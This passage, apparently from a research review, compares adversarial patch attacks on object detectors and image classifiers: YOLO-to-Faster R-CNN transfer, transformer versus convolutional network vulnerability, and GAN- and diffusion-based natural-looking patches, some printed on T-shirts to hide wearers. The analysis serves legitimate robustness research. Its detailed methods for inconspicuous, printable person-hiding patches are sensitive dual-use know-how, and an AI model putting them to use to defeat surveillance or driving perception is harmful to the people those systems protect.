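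Zhu and colleagues attribute much of their success to the way they weight the detectors. At each step, their rule reduces a detector's weight in proportion to its current loss, so detectors that are harder to fool count for less. DOEPatch instead uses a min-max method that favours the detector with the highest loss. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the weighting rule made little difference, since removing it changed the mAP by less than half a point on each detector. Removing the classification term from the loss made the patch slightly stronger on SSD, the unseen detector, and clearly weaker on Faster R-CNN.

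In their 2026 study of higher-order patches, Bayer and colleagues tried to improve transfer by making the surrogate detector harder to attack. They trained a first-order patch against an ordinary YOLOv10, then adversarially trained that detector on the patch. They trained a second-order patch against the hardened detector and repeated the cycle. They tested the patches on 21 ordinary detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12.

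The second-order patches lowered the average AP more than the first-order ones. In later rounds, patches tended to transfer better, though unevenly, if the detector kept training on all earlier patches, and tended to get worse again if it trained only on the newest ones. Bayer and colleagues suggest that the hardened detectors gradually become less similar to ordinary ones, so a patch made for them works less well on ordinary ones. All 21 targets belong to the surrogate's own family and were trained on COCO, which makes this an easier test of transfer than a switch to Faster R-CNN.

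The danger these results imply also depends on how success is measured. Cao and colleagues use a stricter rule, which counts a person as hidden only if no box touches them. Under this rule, their patches reached success rates of at most 52% on unseen detectors and 54% on unseen datasets.

### Does a YOLO patch fool Faster R-CNN or not?

Wu and colleagues found that a YOLOv2 patch lowered the AP of a Faster R-CNN from 82.2 to 21.5. *AdvSerial* reports success rates of 3.81% to 29.90% for the same kind of transfer. In an older study, *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), patches trained on YOLOv2 did not transfer to either Fast R-CNN or Mask R-CNN at all, and succeeded in only 10.5% to 13.8% of cases on YOLOv3.

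Part of the gap arises because any patch covers part of the person. A grey patch alone lowered the AP from 82.2 to 50.0 in Wu and colleagues' test, while grey clothing in *AdvSerial* hid people from Faster R-CNN in only 5.9% of cases. Wu and colleagues' test evidently contained many people who were hard to detect once anything covered them. Their trained pattern removed 57% of the AP that remained with the grey patch. In *AdvSerial*, the YOLOv2 patch by Thys and colleagues succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 25.7% of cases, so it hid about 21% of the people the detector still found in grey clothing. Accounting for the effect of covering makes the gap smaller but does not eliminate it.

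Different metrics probably explain much of the rest. *AdvSerial* counts an attack as successful only when no correct box reaches a confidence of 0.5. If a patch lowers Faster R-CNN's score for a person from 0.95 to 0.6, the attack has failed by that measure. The same drop lowers AP if false alarms elsewhere score more than 0.6, because AP depends on how the boxes rank. A patch that weakens many detections without removing them therefore looks weak in *AdvSerial* and strong in the study that uses AP.

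*AdvSerial* also gives inconsistent figures. Besides the range of 3.81% to 29.90%, it reports that its YOLOv2 texture succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 79.24% of cases, at the usual IoU minimum of 0.5. That would be even stronger transfer than Wu and colleagues found, and the paper does not explain the difference. The lower range is closer to the 20% to 30% that the paper reports for older YOLOv2 patches on Faster R-CNN.

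It is uncertain whether patches transfer better from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN or in the other direction. In *T-SEA*, patches trained on Faster R-CNN reduced YOLOv2's AP to 9.3, while patches trained on YOLOv2 reduced Faster R-CNN's AP to 16.4. Wu and colleagues had concluded the opposite. Grey patches left the APs at 67.8 and 61.8 respectively, so covering part of the image doesn't explain the reversal. Wu and colleagues trained their Faster R-CNN patches on pictures shrunk to 250 pixels on the shorter side but tested them at 800, which may have weakened those patches.

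A pattern trained on YOLO seems to lower Faster R-CNN's scores too, often by a lot in digital tests. Whether it lowers them enough to hide someone is much less certain, particularly when the pattern is printed. The Faster R-CNN model that did so badly in Wu and colleagues' digital test was the hardest of their detectors to fool with printed patterns.

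## Are vision transformers easier to fool with patches than convolutional networks?

Universal patches trained on convolutional networks barely affected the transformer ViT-B/16, but a patch trained on ViT-B/16 itself fooled it almost every time. Kumar and Agarwal, who tested the patches from convolutional networks, say that attention makes the transformer more robust. Several studies that used attacks designed for transformers concluded that attention makes them more vulnerable, but most of these studies computed a new patch for every picture, so they are only indirect evidence about universal patches.

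### How one token can reach all the others

In a convolutional network, a patch's influence spreads outwards layer by layer and fades with distance. In a vision transformer, a token in one corner can change every other token in the very first layer. The network computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. It then compares the query of token i with the key of every token j, which gives a score zᵢⱼ, and updates token i with a weighted sum of all the values:

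new content for token i = Σ aᵢⱼ · vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢₖ)

The formula for the weights aᵢⱼ is called softmax, and it makes them add up to 100%. ViT-B/16 has 196 tokens for the picture and one extra, the class token, which collects the evidence for the label. Suppose all 197 scores are 0 for some query, and a patch then raises the score of one token:

| Score of the patched token | Its weight | Weight of the other 196 together |
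|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 43.1% | 56.9% |
| 8 | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 99.1% | 0.9% |

At a score of 8, the updated token is almost entirely the patch's value. A ResNet-50's final average gives each of the 49 positions a fixed weight of about 2%, so a patch can dominate the average only by producing very large values. In a transformer, a patch can also increase its own weight.

### Damaged tokens and adversarial tokens

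*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) gives the most careful comparison of the two families. It pairs two transformers with ResNets of roughly similar size (DeiT-small with ResNet-50 and DeiT-tiny with ResNet-18), with both models in each pair trained on ImageNet using the same settings. The models in each pair were also about equally accurate on clean images. DeiT-small, for example, scored 79.9% and ResNet-50 scored 78.8%.

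They then altered squares of 16 by 16 pixels that exactly matched the transformers' tokens. Each square covers 0.5% of the picture. Some squares got natural damage, such as noise or blur, at the highest of five strengths. Others got an adversarial pattern, computed separately for each picture and position in 10,000 steps. The table shows how often the models mislabelled pictures that both members of a pair had labelled correctly before:

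| Altered squares | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 damaged | 3.7% | 1.8% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| 96 damaged | 18.2% | 7.4% | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| All 196 damaged | 49.8% | 38.9% | 61.3% | 55.9% |
| 1 adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 63.3% |
| 2 adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% | 73.8% | 95.8% |
| 4 adversarial | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |

The transformers withstood natural damage better, but a single adversarial square fooled DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet-50. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention, because their attention maps show that the transformers gave little weight to naturally damaged squares but focused on adversarial ones.

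They also tested this explanation by dividing every score by a constant T before the softmax, which evens out the weights. In the example above, T = 2 would lower the patched token's score from 8 to 4 and its weight from 93.8% to 21.8%. This change made the transformers more robust to adversarial patches and hardly affected their accuracy on clean pictures.

MLP-Mixer cuts the picture into the same squares as the transformers and also combines all of them in every layer, but it has no attention, so its weights stay the same for every picture. One adversarial square fooled it in 31.4% of cases, about as often as ResNet-50. The transformers' weakness therefore seems to come less from combining all the squares than from using weights that the patch itself can change. However, this is only one model, and it wasn't matched in size to the others.

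### A shift of one pixel

When Gu and colleagues moved a finished patch by one pixel, its success rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to about 0.3%. The shifted patch no longer lined up with the token grid, so no token contained all of it. When they moved the patch by 16 pixels, so that it exactly covered the next token, it succeeded about 8% of the time. On DeiT-tiny, the rates were about 2.5% after a one-pixel shift and 29% after a 16-pixel shift.

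Gu and colleagues describe the patch as still highly effective when it lands on another token. That overstates the result for DeiT-small, where the shifted patch lost most of its effect. ResNet-50 was just as sensitive to a one-pixel shift, after which the patch's success rate was 0.06%. On the transformers, the patch regains some of its effect when shifted to the next token, whereas on ResNet-50 its success rate stayed below 0.5% at that shift.

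The token grid would be an obstacle for a printed patch, which would line up with it by chance at only one of 256 offsets. But an attacker can train a patch for a position off the grid. When Gu and colleagues trained patches at random positions, the success rate on DeiT-small was 47.9%, lower than on the grid but well above the 30.6% for ResNet-50.

### Training a patch to attract attention

Ordinary patch training only raises the model's error and leaves it to the gradient to find a way. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, added a second goal, which is to make the other tokens attend to the patch. Their loss, which the attacker maximizes, is

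J = classification error + α · (sum of all attention weights on the patched token)

The sum covers all layers, queries and attention heads, which are the parallel copies of the attention operation in each layer. The attack places the patch at the token that already gets the most attention in the fifth layer. It computes each patch for one picture.

Fu and colleagues compared the families on 2,500 ImageNet pictures with one altered token. For this comparison they used only the ordinary classification loss and reported the accuracy that remained. The table gives the result for the most effective way of choosing the position on each model:

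| Transformer | Accuracy left | Convolutional network | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti (tiny) | 4.0% | ResNet-18 | 12.7% |
| DeiT-S (small) | 6.3% | ResNet-50 | 24.0% |
| DeiT-B (base) | 22.1% | ResNet-152 | 22.6% |

They conclude that transformers are consistently less robust, but the largest pair is nearly tied. Adding the attention term lowered DeiT-B's accuracy only from 22.1% to 19.0%, so the ordinary loss caused most of the drop in accuracy.

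Which family was easier to fool also depended on how much the patch could change the picture. When Fu and colleagues limited the change in each colour value to 8 on the 255-point scale, DeiT-S kept an accuracy of 66.8% and ResNet-50 only 51.2%. With a limit of 128, the transformer did worse, at 14.5% against 24.6%. Gu and colleagues also tried a limit of 8 but found the transformer slightly more vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 4.1% on DeiT-small and 2.9% on ResNet-50. They trained both models the same way, while Fu and colleagues used the developers' published models, so different training may explain part of the disagreement. The results without a limit are the relevant ones for a visible patch, which can take any colour.

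Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, argue against using a loss on the attention weights, because softmax weakens its gradient. If a token has weight a, a small increase in its score raises the weight at a rate of a(1 − a). For a token with 0.5% of the attention, that rate is only about 0.005, so training gets almost no signal where a signal matters most. In real transformers, they similarly found that the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values.

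Their attack, Attention-Fool, therefore maximizes the scores before the softmax:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢₚ, where p is the patched token and i runs over all n queries

They compute this for every head and layer and combine the results so that the most easily fooled heads count most. The queries in a trained transformer tend to lie close to each other and far from the keys, so one pattern can raise many scores together by moving a single key closer to all the queries.

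Lovisotto and colleagues also computed a new patch for each picture. They put each 16-by-16-pixel patch in the top left corner and measured the models' remaining accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Models marked "384" take larger pictures, so the patch covers only 0.17% of each one.

| Model | No patch | Ordinary loss | With the attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | Not applicable |
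| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

(The attention loss in this table is a version that raises only the class token's attention to the patch.)

Placing the patch in the corner favours the ResNet, because pixels near the edge influence fewer of its later values. Moving the patch to the centre lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 31.1% but left DeiT-B's about the same, at 11.7%, so the gap between them shrank from 36 points to 19. DeiT-B is also more than three times as large as ResNet-50, so the comparison doesn't control for size.

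### One token in DETR

The clearest evidence that a patch can work through attention comes from DETR, a detector that runs a convolutional network over the picture and passes the resulting grid of features to a transformer as tokens. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 64 by 64 pixel patch near the top left corner, covering less than 0.64% of the picture, and trained it to make DETR detect nothing. The patch was remote but not universal, since they computed it separately for each of 100 COCO pictures.

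They also ran a repair test. In the patched picture, they replaced the one token they had targeted with the same token from the clean picture, and left all the others as they were. The table gives the mAP for four versions of DETR, which differ in the size of the convolutional network and the fineness of its grid:

| Version of DETR | No patch | Ordinary loss | With the attention loss | Attention loss, token restored |
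|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 | 51.9 |
| ResNet-50, fine grid | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 | 52.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 48.9 |
| ResNet-101, fine grid | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 | 56.6 |

Restoring one token out of at least 625 undid nearly all the damage. For patches trained with the ordinary loss, the same restoration raised mAP by at most about 4 points, so their effect must be more spread out. A convolutional detector has no equivalent single point of failure.

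The study included no convolutional detector, so it doesn't show that DETR is easier to fool than YOLO. Lee and Kolter's remote patch had already worked well against YOLOv3, which has no attention to exploit. A patch's success on one transformer detector is also little evidence of how well it would transfer to YOLO, or how well a patch made for YOLO would transfer to a transformer detector.

### A stronger attack on both families

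If an attacker can choose the best position, the gap between the families almost disappears. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) briefly trained a patch at each of 365 positions in every picture, 196 on the token grid and 169 off it, then continued with the most promising fifth. These patches, again made for one picture each and 16 pixels wide, reduced accuracy to 0% for DeiT-S and 1.2% for ResNet-50. The third model they tested, XCiT-S, was the most robust at 4.1%. It is also a transformer, but it uses a different form of attention and adds convolutions.

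Patches placed off the grid also reduced DeiT-S's accuracy to 0%, so alignment gives little protection against an attacker who trains the patch for its actual position. Croce and Hein also attacked DeiT-B in the top left corner, where Attention-Fool had left 13.1% accuracy, and reached 0% without an attention loss. Much of the apparent difference between attacks, or between models, may have come from training that failed to find the best patch.

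These accuracies are too close to zero to rank the two families. Networks with adversarial training keep enough accuracy to compare. With that training, DeiT-S kept 21.4% and ResNet-50 kept 14.5%, the reverse of the order in the earlier studies.

### How much depends on training

According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), Bai and colleagues (2021) matched the training of DeiT-S and ResNet-50 and found the two models about equally robust, including against patches made of textures. This contradicts Gu and colleagues, who also matched the training. The two studies used different attacks, and an attacker limited to textures presumably has less freedom than one who can set every pixel.

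Within each family, training affects how vulnerable a model is to patches. ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same architecture, but Attention-Fool reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 0.1% and DeiT-B's to 13.1%. In a small test on a ResNet-18, Gu and colleagues found that adding a second normalization technique to training raised a patch's success rate from 51.3% to 71.1%, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

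Universal patches show the same spread, with success rates from 40% to 99.97% on the four ViT-B/16 transformers that Cools and colleagues attacked. They trained the patch for the most robust model for the fewest steps, 3,024 compared with 5,328 for DINOv3. That can't be the main reason for the model's robustness, because a patch trained for 3,039 steps fooled the original DINO almost every time. Since models with the same architecture can differ this much, it is risky to compare families using only one model from each.

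### Universal patches at any position

The results for per-picture patches are weak evidence about universal ones. When Gu and colleagues pasted a patch made for one picture into others, it fooled DeiT-small in 2.1% of cases, DeiT-tiny in 6.4% and ResNet-18 in 3.4%. They chose per-picture attacks because universal patches rarely work when they cover only 0.5% of the picture.

Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, trained larger patches to produce a chosen label on any picture and at any position. Instead of adjusting the patch's pixels directly, Shao trained a small convolutional network that turns random noise into a patch. The program pastes the patch at a random place, runs the fixed transformer on the result, and changes the small network to make the target label more likely. These are the success rates on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels:

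| Model | 48 pixels (4.6% of the picture) | 64 pixels (8.2%) | 80 pixels (12.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 6.7% | 69.6% | 97.1% |
| ViT-L/16 (larger) | 2.7% | 64.3% | 88.7% |
| Swin-B | 59.5% | 96.8% | 99.6% |

Larger patches work better in part because they always cover some tokens completely. A 16-pixel patch that isn't aligned with the token grid covers none completely, but wherever it is placed, a 48-pixel patch covers at least four, a 64-pixel patch at least nine and an 80-pixel patch at least 16. The pattern still has to work at any alignment with the grid.

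Shao did not test a convolutional network, but fooling ViT-B/16 required a patch about as large as Brown's, which covered roughly 10% of the picture. Brown's task was harder, so these results do not suggest that a universal patch can be smaller on a transformer.

The results for Swin-B complicate the explanation based on attention. In Swin transformers, each token attends only to others in the same small window. Gu and colleagues had found these models as robust as convolutional networks, supposedly because one token can't dominate attention across the whole image. In Shao's test, however, Swin-B was by far the easiest to fool. This could be because the patches were much larger or because the models had not been trained alike.

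Shao did not compare the method with ordinary patch training at random positions. Cools and colleagues fooled transformers with ordinary training, but their patches covered at least 30% of the picture. Shao also printed patches on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone, indoors and outdoors. The published examples include tilted and bent prints that still worked, but Shao reports no success rate.

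### Patches from one family, tested on the other

Patches trained only on convolutional networks make transformers look robust. In Kumar and Agarwal's tests, patches trained on three convolutional networks lowered the accuracy of Swin-Tiny, a transformer, from 85.7% to 83.7%, and that of Xception, a convolutional network, from 74.9% to 38.9%. Neither network was used to train the patches, but Xception's architecture is closer to those that were. A fair test would also include patches trained on transformers.

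The newest attempt to fool both vision transformers and convolutional networks is a universal patch for semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel a class such as "road" or "pole". In an earlier study of segmentation models, *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a patch trained on the convolutional network PIDNet-L lowered that network's score from 90.0% to 79.1% but had almost no effect on the other models.

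*OmniPatch* (Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trains its patch first on SegFormer, a transformer, and then on SegFormer and the convolutional PIDNet-S together. An extra term in the loss rewards changes to the patch that help against both models, because otherwise the two models' gradients often point in different directions. The patch covers 1.9% of a street scene. The attack uses the same pattern in every picture but chooses a new position each time, near poles where SegFormer is least certain.

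The score is the mean IoU between the predicted and the true areas of each class:

| Model | Role | No patch | Random patch | OmniPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer (transformer) | Surrogate | 74.3% | 74.3% | 67.8% |
| PIDNet-S | Surrogate | 87.0% | 86.5% | 73.0% |
| PIDNet-M | Unseen | 86.8% | 86.2% | 73.9% |
| PIDNet-L | Unseen | 90.4% | 90.0% | 75.3% |
| BiSeNetV1 | Unseen | 71.5% | 70.6% | 64.1% |
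| BiSeNetV2 | Unseen | 69.1% | 68.5% | 60.4% |

The patch clearly transfers to the four convolutional networks it was not trained on, including two from a different family than PIDNet. The experiment didn't test transfer to an unseen transformer. Aggarwal and colleagues chose a transformer for the first stage because they consider transformers easier to destabilize, yet SegFormer lost only half as many points as PIDNet-S. SegFormer processed shrunken images, which may have weakened the patch.

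Much of the patch's effect depends on its position. When OmniPatch was placed at random, PIDNet-L scored 83.8% instead of 75.3%. Without the term that aligns the gradients, PIDNet-S scored 77.7% and SegFormer 68.1%, so the term helped mainly against the convolutional network. All these tests were digital.

### What the comparison supports

The evidence suggests that an ordinary transformer is easier to fool than a similar ResNet when a tiny patch is made for one picture and one position. The best support comes from Gu and colleagues' matched pairs of models, and the repair test on DETR shows that attention can be the cause. The difference shrinks or disappears when the attacker can choose the patch's position, and adversarial training can reverse it.

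The question is still open for universal patches. No study has trained the same universal patch, with equal effort, on a transformer and a convolutional network that were themselves trained the same way. Gu and colleagues' DeiT-small and ResNet-50 would suit that test, with patches of several sizes at random positions and a plain square as the control. For now, whether the attacker trained the patch on the target model is a better guide to its success than whether that model is a transformer.

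## Can a patch look like an ordinary picture and still work?

Most patches that hide people from detectors look like bright abstract art, because nothing in their training favours any other appearance. Clipping is the only firm limit on their colours. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Diffusion to Confusion* that a patch covers little of the picture, so it has to alter its pixels strongly to have much effect. Penalties on roughness and unprintable colours still allow garish patterns, since these can be smooth and printable.

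### Staying close to a chosen picture

One remedy is to pick an ordinary picture q and keep every colour value of the patch p close to it:

minimize J(p), with |pᵢ − qᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

Here J is the detection loss. With ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, each value can change by at most 0.1 in either direction, a fifth of its range in total. This removes most of the freedom that made the patch strong. ShapeShifter's fainter stop sign had the same problem, though it used a penalty instead of a fixed limit, and Brown's tie-dye patches needed much more area.

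Universal Physical Camouflage (UPC), an earlier attack on detectors, uses a fixed limit of this kind. In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) tested a UPC patch trained on Faster R-CNN. That detector's AP was 61.9% with the UPC patch and 61.5% with a plain grey patch. On five versions of YOLO, the UPC patch lowered AP by 2 to 24 points more than the grey patch did.

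Yan and colleagues still use a softer constraint in their 2026 pedestrian patch, an extra loss meant to blend the patch into clothing. But they list its appearance as a remaining weakness and suggest disguising it as a common pattern.

### Searching among pictures a generator can make

The other remedy is to search only among pictures that an image-generating model can produce. Hu and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a picture, and the discriminator tries to tell such pictures from real photographs. After training, the attacker keeps the generator fixed and looks for a z whose picture fools the detector:

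minimize over z: J(G(z)) + λ · TV(G(z))

TV is the usual smoothness penalty, and λ is its weight. Backpropagation passes through the detector and the pasted patch as before, then continues through the generator to z. The program updates z instead of changing pixels directly.

BigGAN, their main generator, takes 120 numbers and a class, such as "dog", and returns an image of 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 colour values. Turning one pixel of the dog's nose green might lower the detector's score, but the program can't do that unless some change to the 120 numbers alters only that pixel. This restriction keeps the patch looking like a dog but also rules out most of the strongest patterns.

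What a generator has learned to draw probably matters more than how many numbers control it. StyleGAN2 takes 512 numbers, but the version that Hu and colleagues tried could draw only anime faces. Its patches left YOLOv4-tiny with an AP of 34% to 40%, while a dog patch from BigGAN lowered it to 8.7%.

A generator also produces nonsense if its input is too unusual, so Hu and colleagues kept each number in the input z between −τ and τ. The generator was trained on numbers from a standard normal distribution, in which only about one in 370 lies beyond ±3. For the patches, they usually set τ to 50, which allows inputs far outside that range, so much of the natural look must have come from the generator and the fixed class. When ten people ranked five patches made with inputs of different sizes, the less natural patches were stronger.

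Hu and colleagues consider this trade-off inevitable. A detector trained on many photographs has learned to ignore most natural variation, so making a patch look more natural also makes it more like what the detector already handles well.

### How strong the GAN patches were

Hu and colleagues trained a separate patch on each of six detectors and tested the patches on INRIA pictures of people. The table compares these patches with the one by Thys and colleagues, which could take any appearance but was trained only on YOLOv2. The control is whichever of the grey, white and random patches lowered AP most. All values are AP in percent, with the detector's own output on clean pictures counted as 100.

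| Detector | Control | GAN patch trained on this detector | Thys and colleagues, trained on YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 69.6 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 73.8 | 34.9 | 22.5 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 66.5 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| YOLOv4 | 66.5 | 22.6 | 12.9 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 59.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.5 | 42.5 | 39.4 |

The GAN patches clearly work, but the unconstrained patch beat them on every detector, including five it had never been trained on. The gap widens when both patches are trained on YOLOv2. Average AP on the other five detectors was then 40.7% with the GAN patch and 17.4% with the unconstrained one, compared with 65.6% for the controls. Making this patch look natural therefore removed about half of its effect on unseen detectors.

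It was also hard to make the GAN patches robust. Hu and colleagues added six transformations to the training one at a time, and only rotation in the patch's own plane helped. A patch trained and tested with all six left the detector with an AP of 60.4%, hardly better than the 63.4% for a patch trained with none. They suspect that the generator's range of images is too limited to include one that survives every transformation.

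When a person wore a T-shirt with a patch trained on YOLOv4-tiny, that detector found the wearer from about two metres in only 24% to 38% of cases indoors and 43% to 44% outdoors. It always found a person in an ordinary shirt standing alongside. A shirt with an ordinary picture of a dog would have been a better control.

### Flowers that turned black

Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022), in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, tested GAN patches on a harder task. A single patch at a fixed position had to hide all the objects in the scene from YOLOv3, including those it didn't cover. They used BigGAN and a smaller network, DCGAN, which they trained on 1,385 photographs of flowers.

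At first, training made the pictures look unnatural. In trials on a single photograph, the DCGAN flowers grew darker with each round, and a BigGAN daisy turned completely black. Randomly varying the patch's brightness and contrast and adding noise during training fixed this for BigGAN, but the universal DCGAN patch was still too distorted to recognize as a flower.

They also tried training the GAN and the patch together. One version produced distorted pictures that had no effect on surrounding objects. Updating the generator twice per round produced realistic flowers, but the species kept changing between rounds.

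For the universal patches, they trained on 1,101 COCO pictures and tested on 45:

| Patch | AP for people |
|---|---|
| None | 80.3% |
| Black square | 55.2% |
| GAN and patch trained together | 46.0% |
| DCGAN flower | 41.2% |
| Daisy made with Hu and colleagues' code | 40.4% |
| BigGAN daisies, two versions | 39.3% and 32.0% |
| Unconstrained | 28.4% |

With the black square as the baseline, the better BigGAN daisy kept 87% of the unconstrained patch's effect and the other version kept 59%. These figures are rough, because there were few test pictures and the patches differed in size, at 64 pixels wide for DCGAN and 128 for BigGAN. The mAP over all classes is even less informative, because the black square alone lowered it from 43.8% to 4.2%, slightly below the 4.4% for one of the daisies.

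### What diffusion models changed

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by a written description. Lin and colleagues were the first to use one for patches against detectors. They chose Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the picture, and their program runs as follows:

1. It generates a starting picture from a description such as "dog".
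2. It mixes noise into the picture, up to about the halfway level.
3. It removes the noise again in three steps, guided by the same description.
4. It pastes the result onto people in the training pictures and takes the detector's highest "person" score.
5. It sends the gradient back through the denoising, updates the picture and returns to step 2.

Step 2 computes

x_t = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · n

where x₀ is the current picture, n is random noise, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. Every round of denoising pulls the picture back towards something the model considers a dog, while the detector's gradient pulls it away.

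The amount of noise sets the balance between a natural look and a working attack. Below about 30% of the full level, the results resembled the earlier GAN patches. Above 70%, the finished picture hardly depended on the one being updated, so the gradient almost vanished. Without the description, a patch against YOLOv4-tiny lost its natural look, while AP barely changed (8.2% instead of 8.5%).

On the six detectors in the table above, AP was 0.2 to 8.2 points lower with the diffusion patches than with the GAN patches. Lin and colleagues also report better results across models, but only their patch trained on all nine test detectors supports this. Average AP was 32.4% with that patch and 37.0% with the GAN patch. Their best patch trained on a single detector was slightly weaker than the GAN patch, with an average AP of 38.4%. The average was 19.9% with the unconstrained patch and 66.2% with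 the picture before optimization.

Later methods mostly differ in what they change inside the diffusion process. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes attacks that alter the compressed picture directly, alter its frequencies at the noisiest step, or start from a picture the attacker supplies.

*BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2024) takes the last approach, so an attacker could start with a favourite cartoon or logo. The attack first replaces the picture's background with a plain colour. It then uses null-text inversion, which runs the diffusion process backwards to find a half-noisy version of the picture and adjusts the guidance until denoising restores the original almost exactly. Finally, it adds a small change δ to the half-noisy version, with no value in δ larger than 0.5, and trains δ against the detector.

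Each update involves 25 denoising steps, and storing the gradient through all of them would take too much memory. Wang and colleagues therefore ignore how the network's noise prediction depends on its input, which turns each step into a simple scaling. They start halfway because small changes grow over the full 50 steps until the subject is lost.

They tested the patches on INRIA with the confidence and IoU thresholds both at 0.5. These are success rates for seven of the 11 detectors, each attacked with a patch trained on it:

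| Detector | Grey patch | Picture before optimization | BadPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | 25.2% | 38.1% | 86.1% |
| YOLOv5s | 15.5% | 35.0% | 69.9% |
| YOLOv10s | 13.2% | 16.0% | 66.1% |
| YOLOv12s | 12.3% | 17.4% | 63.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 17.3% | 23.3% | 38.5% |
| DETR | 34.4% | 33.6% | 46.5% |
| RT-DETR | 16.5% | 27.3% | 56.3% |

Natural-looking patches can therefore fool recent detectors, at least in digital tests. The middle column shows that the ordinary picture hid more than twice as many people from YOLOv5s as a grey patch did. A study with only a grey control would therefore overstate the effect of optimization, because part of that effect comes from the picture itself. Against DETR, optimization added only 13 points.

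Wang and colleagues also printed nine designs on T-shirts and took 1,131 photographs with the help of 20 volunteers. They plot YOLOv5s's results at several confidence thresholds, but they don't plot results for an ordinary printed shirt.

### Searching without gradients

A generator also helps an attacker who can't compute gradients. Choosing 49,152 colour values by trial and error is hopeless unless each trial is very informative, but choosing the generator's 120 input numbers is manageable. Lapid and Sipper's "Patch of Invisibility", summarized in *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* (2023), uses this approach to hide people from detectors. Its search method, an evolution strategy, samples variations of the generator's input, runs the resulting pictures through the detector and moves towards the inputs that worked best.

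The attack produced printable patches that fooled several detectors. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* lists it among black-box attacks, alongside CamoPatch, which evolves patches to match the surrounding texture.

### The price of looking natural

Estimates of how much effectiveness a patch loses by looking natural vary widely, even on the same dataset. Wang and colleagues report that their natural-looking patch, BadPatch, beats the patch by Thys and colleagues by 10.1 points on YOLOv4-tiny. However, they trained BadPatch on that detector and the older patch on YOLOv2, so the result doesn't show that looking natural makes a patch more effective.

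Their table also includes four patches that were all trained on YOLOv4-tiny, which allows a fairer comparison. The right-hand column is an average calculated from their results on the other ten detectors.

| Patch | Success on YOLOv4-tiny | Average on ten other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| T-SEA (unconstrained) | 56.8% | 44.1% |
| BadPatch | 79.1% | 38.1% |
| Hu and colleagues (GAN) | 78.9% | 36.3% |
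| Lin and colleagues (diffusion) | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Picture before optimization | 36.9% | 25.7% |

The natural patches worked better than T-SEA's on the detector they were trained on but transferred less well to others. With the unoptimized picture as the baseline, their effect on the other detectors was 45% to 67% of T-SEA's. T-SEA was designed for transfer, so it may not represent unconstrained patches in general.

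Zheng and colleagues found in their benchmark that natural-looking patches lost much more of their effect. The detectors' AP for people averaged 92.7% on clean pictures. Without a defence, three kinds of patch not designed to look natural reduced it to between 34% and 44%, while the GAN patch reduced it to 73.5% and the diffusion patch to 71.2%. The natural-looking patches therefore had about a third of the effect of the strongest other patch, and part of that must come from covering the body.

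These averages can't cover all 11 detectors in the benchmark. Even if the three other main attacks had reduced AP to zero, the eight together would average 32%, which is higher than the 30.7% mean for all hiding patches across the 11 detectors. The gap may therefore be larger or smaller across all 11.

Tuning probably explains much of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues say they optimized each patch further for better results, and Lin and colleagues say that GAN patches need a lot of manual adjustment. When other researchers rerun the method, it often does worse. In *AdvLogo* (2024), a GAN patch trained on YOLOv4 left that detector with an AP of 72.5% on INRIA, compared with 22.6% in the original paper. The published results show what an attacker can achieve with extensive tuning, so the reruns are a better guide to a first attempt.

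Attack strength also trades off against appearance within a single method. BadPatch can be run a second time on its own output, as Wang and colleagues did for the results above. On YOLOv5s, the second run raised the success rate from 65.6% to 69.9%, but lowered the patch's similarity to a description of the original picture from 73.2% to 60.0%. That similarity, computed with CLIP, measures whether the subject is still recognizable, which isn't quite the same as whether people find the picture natural.

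### Inconspicuous to whom?

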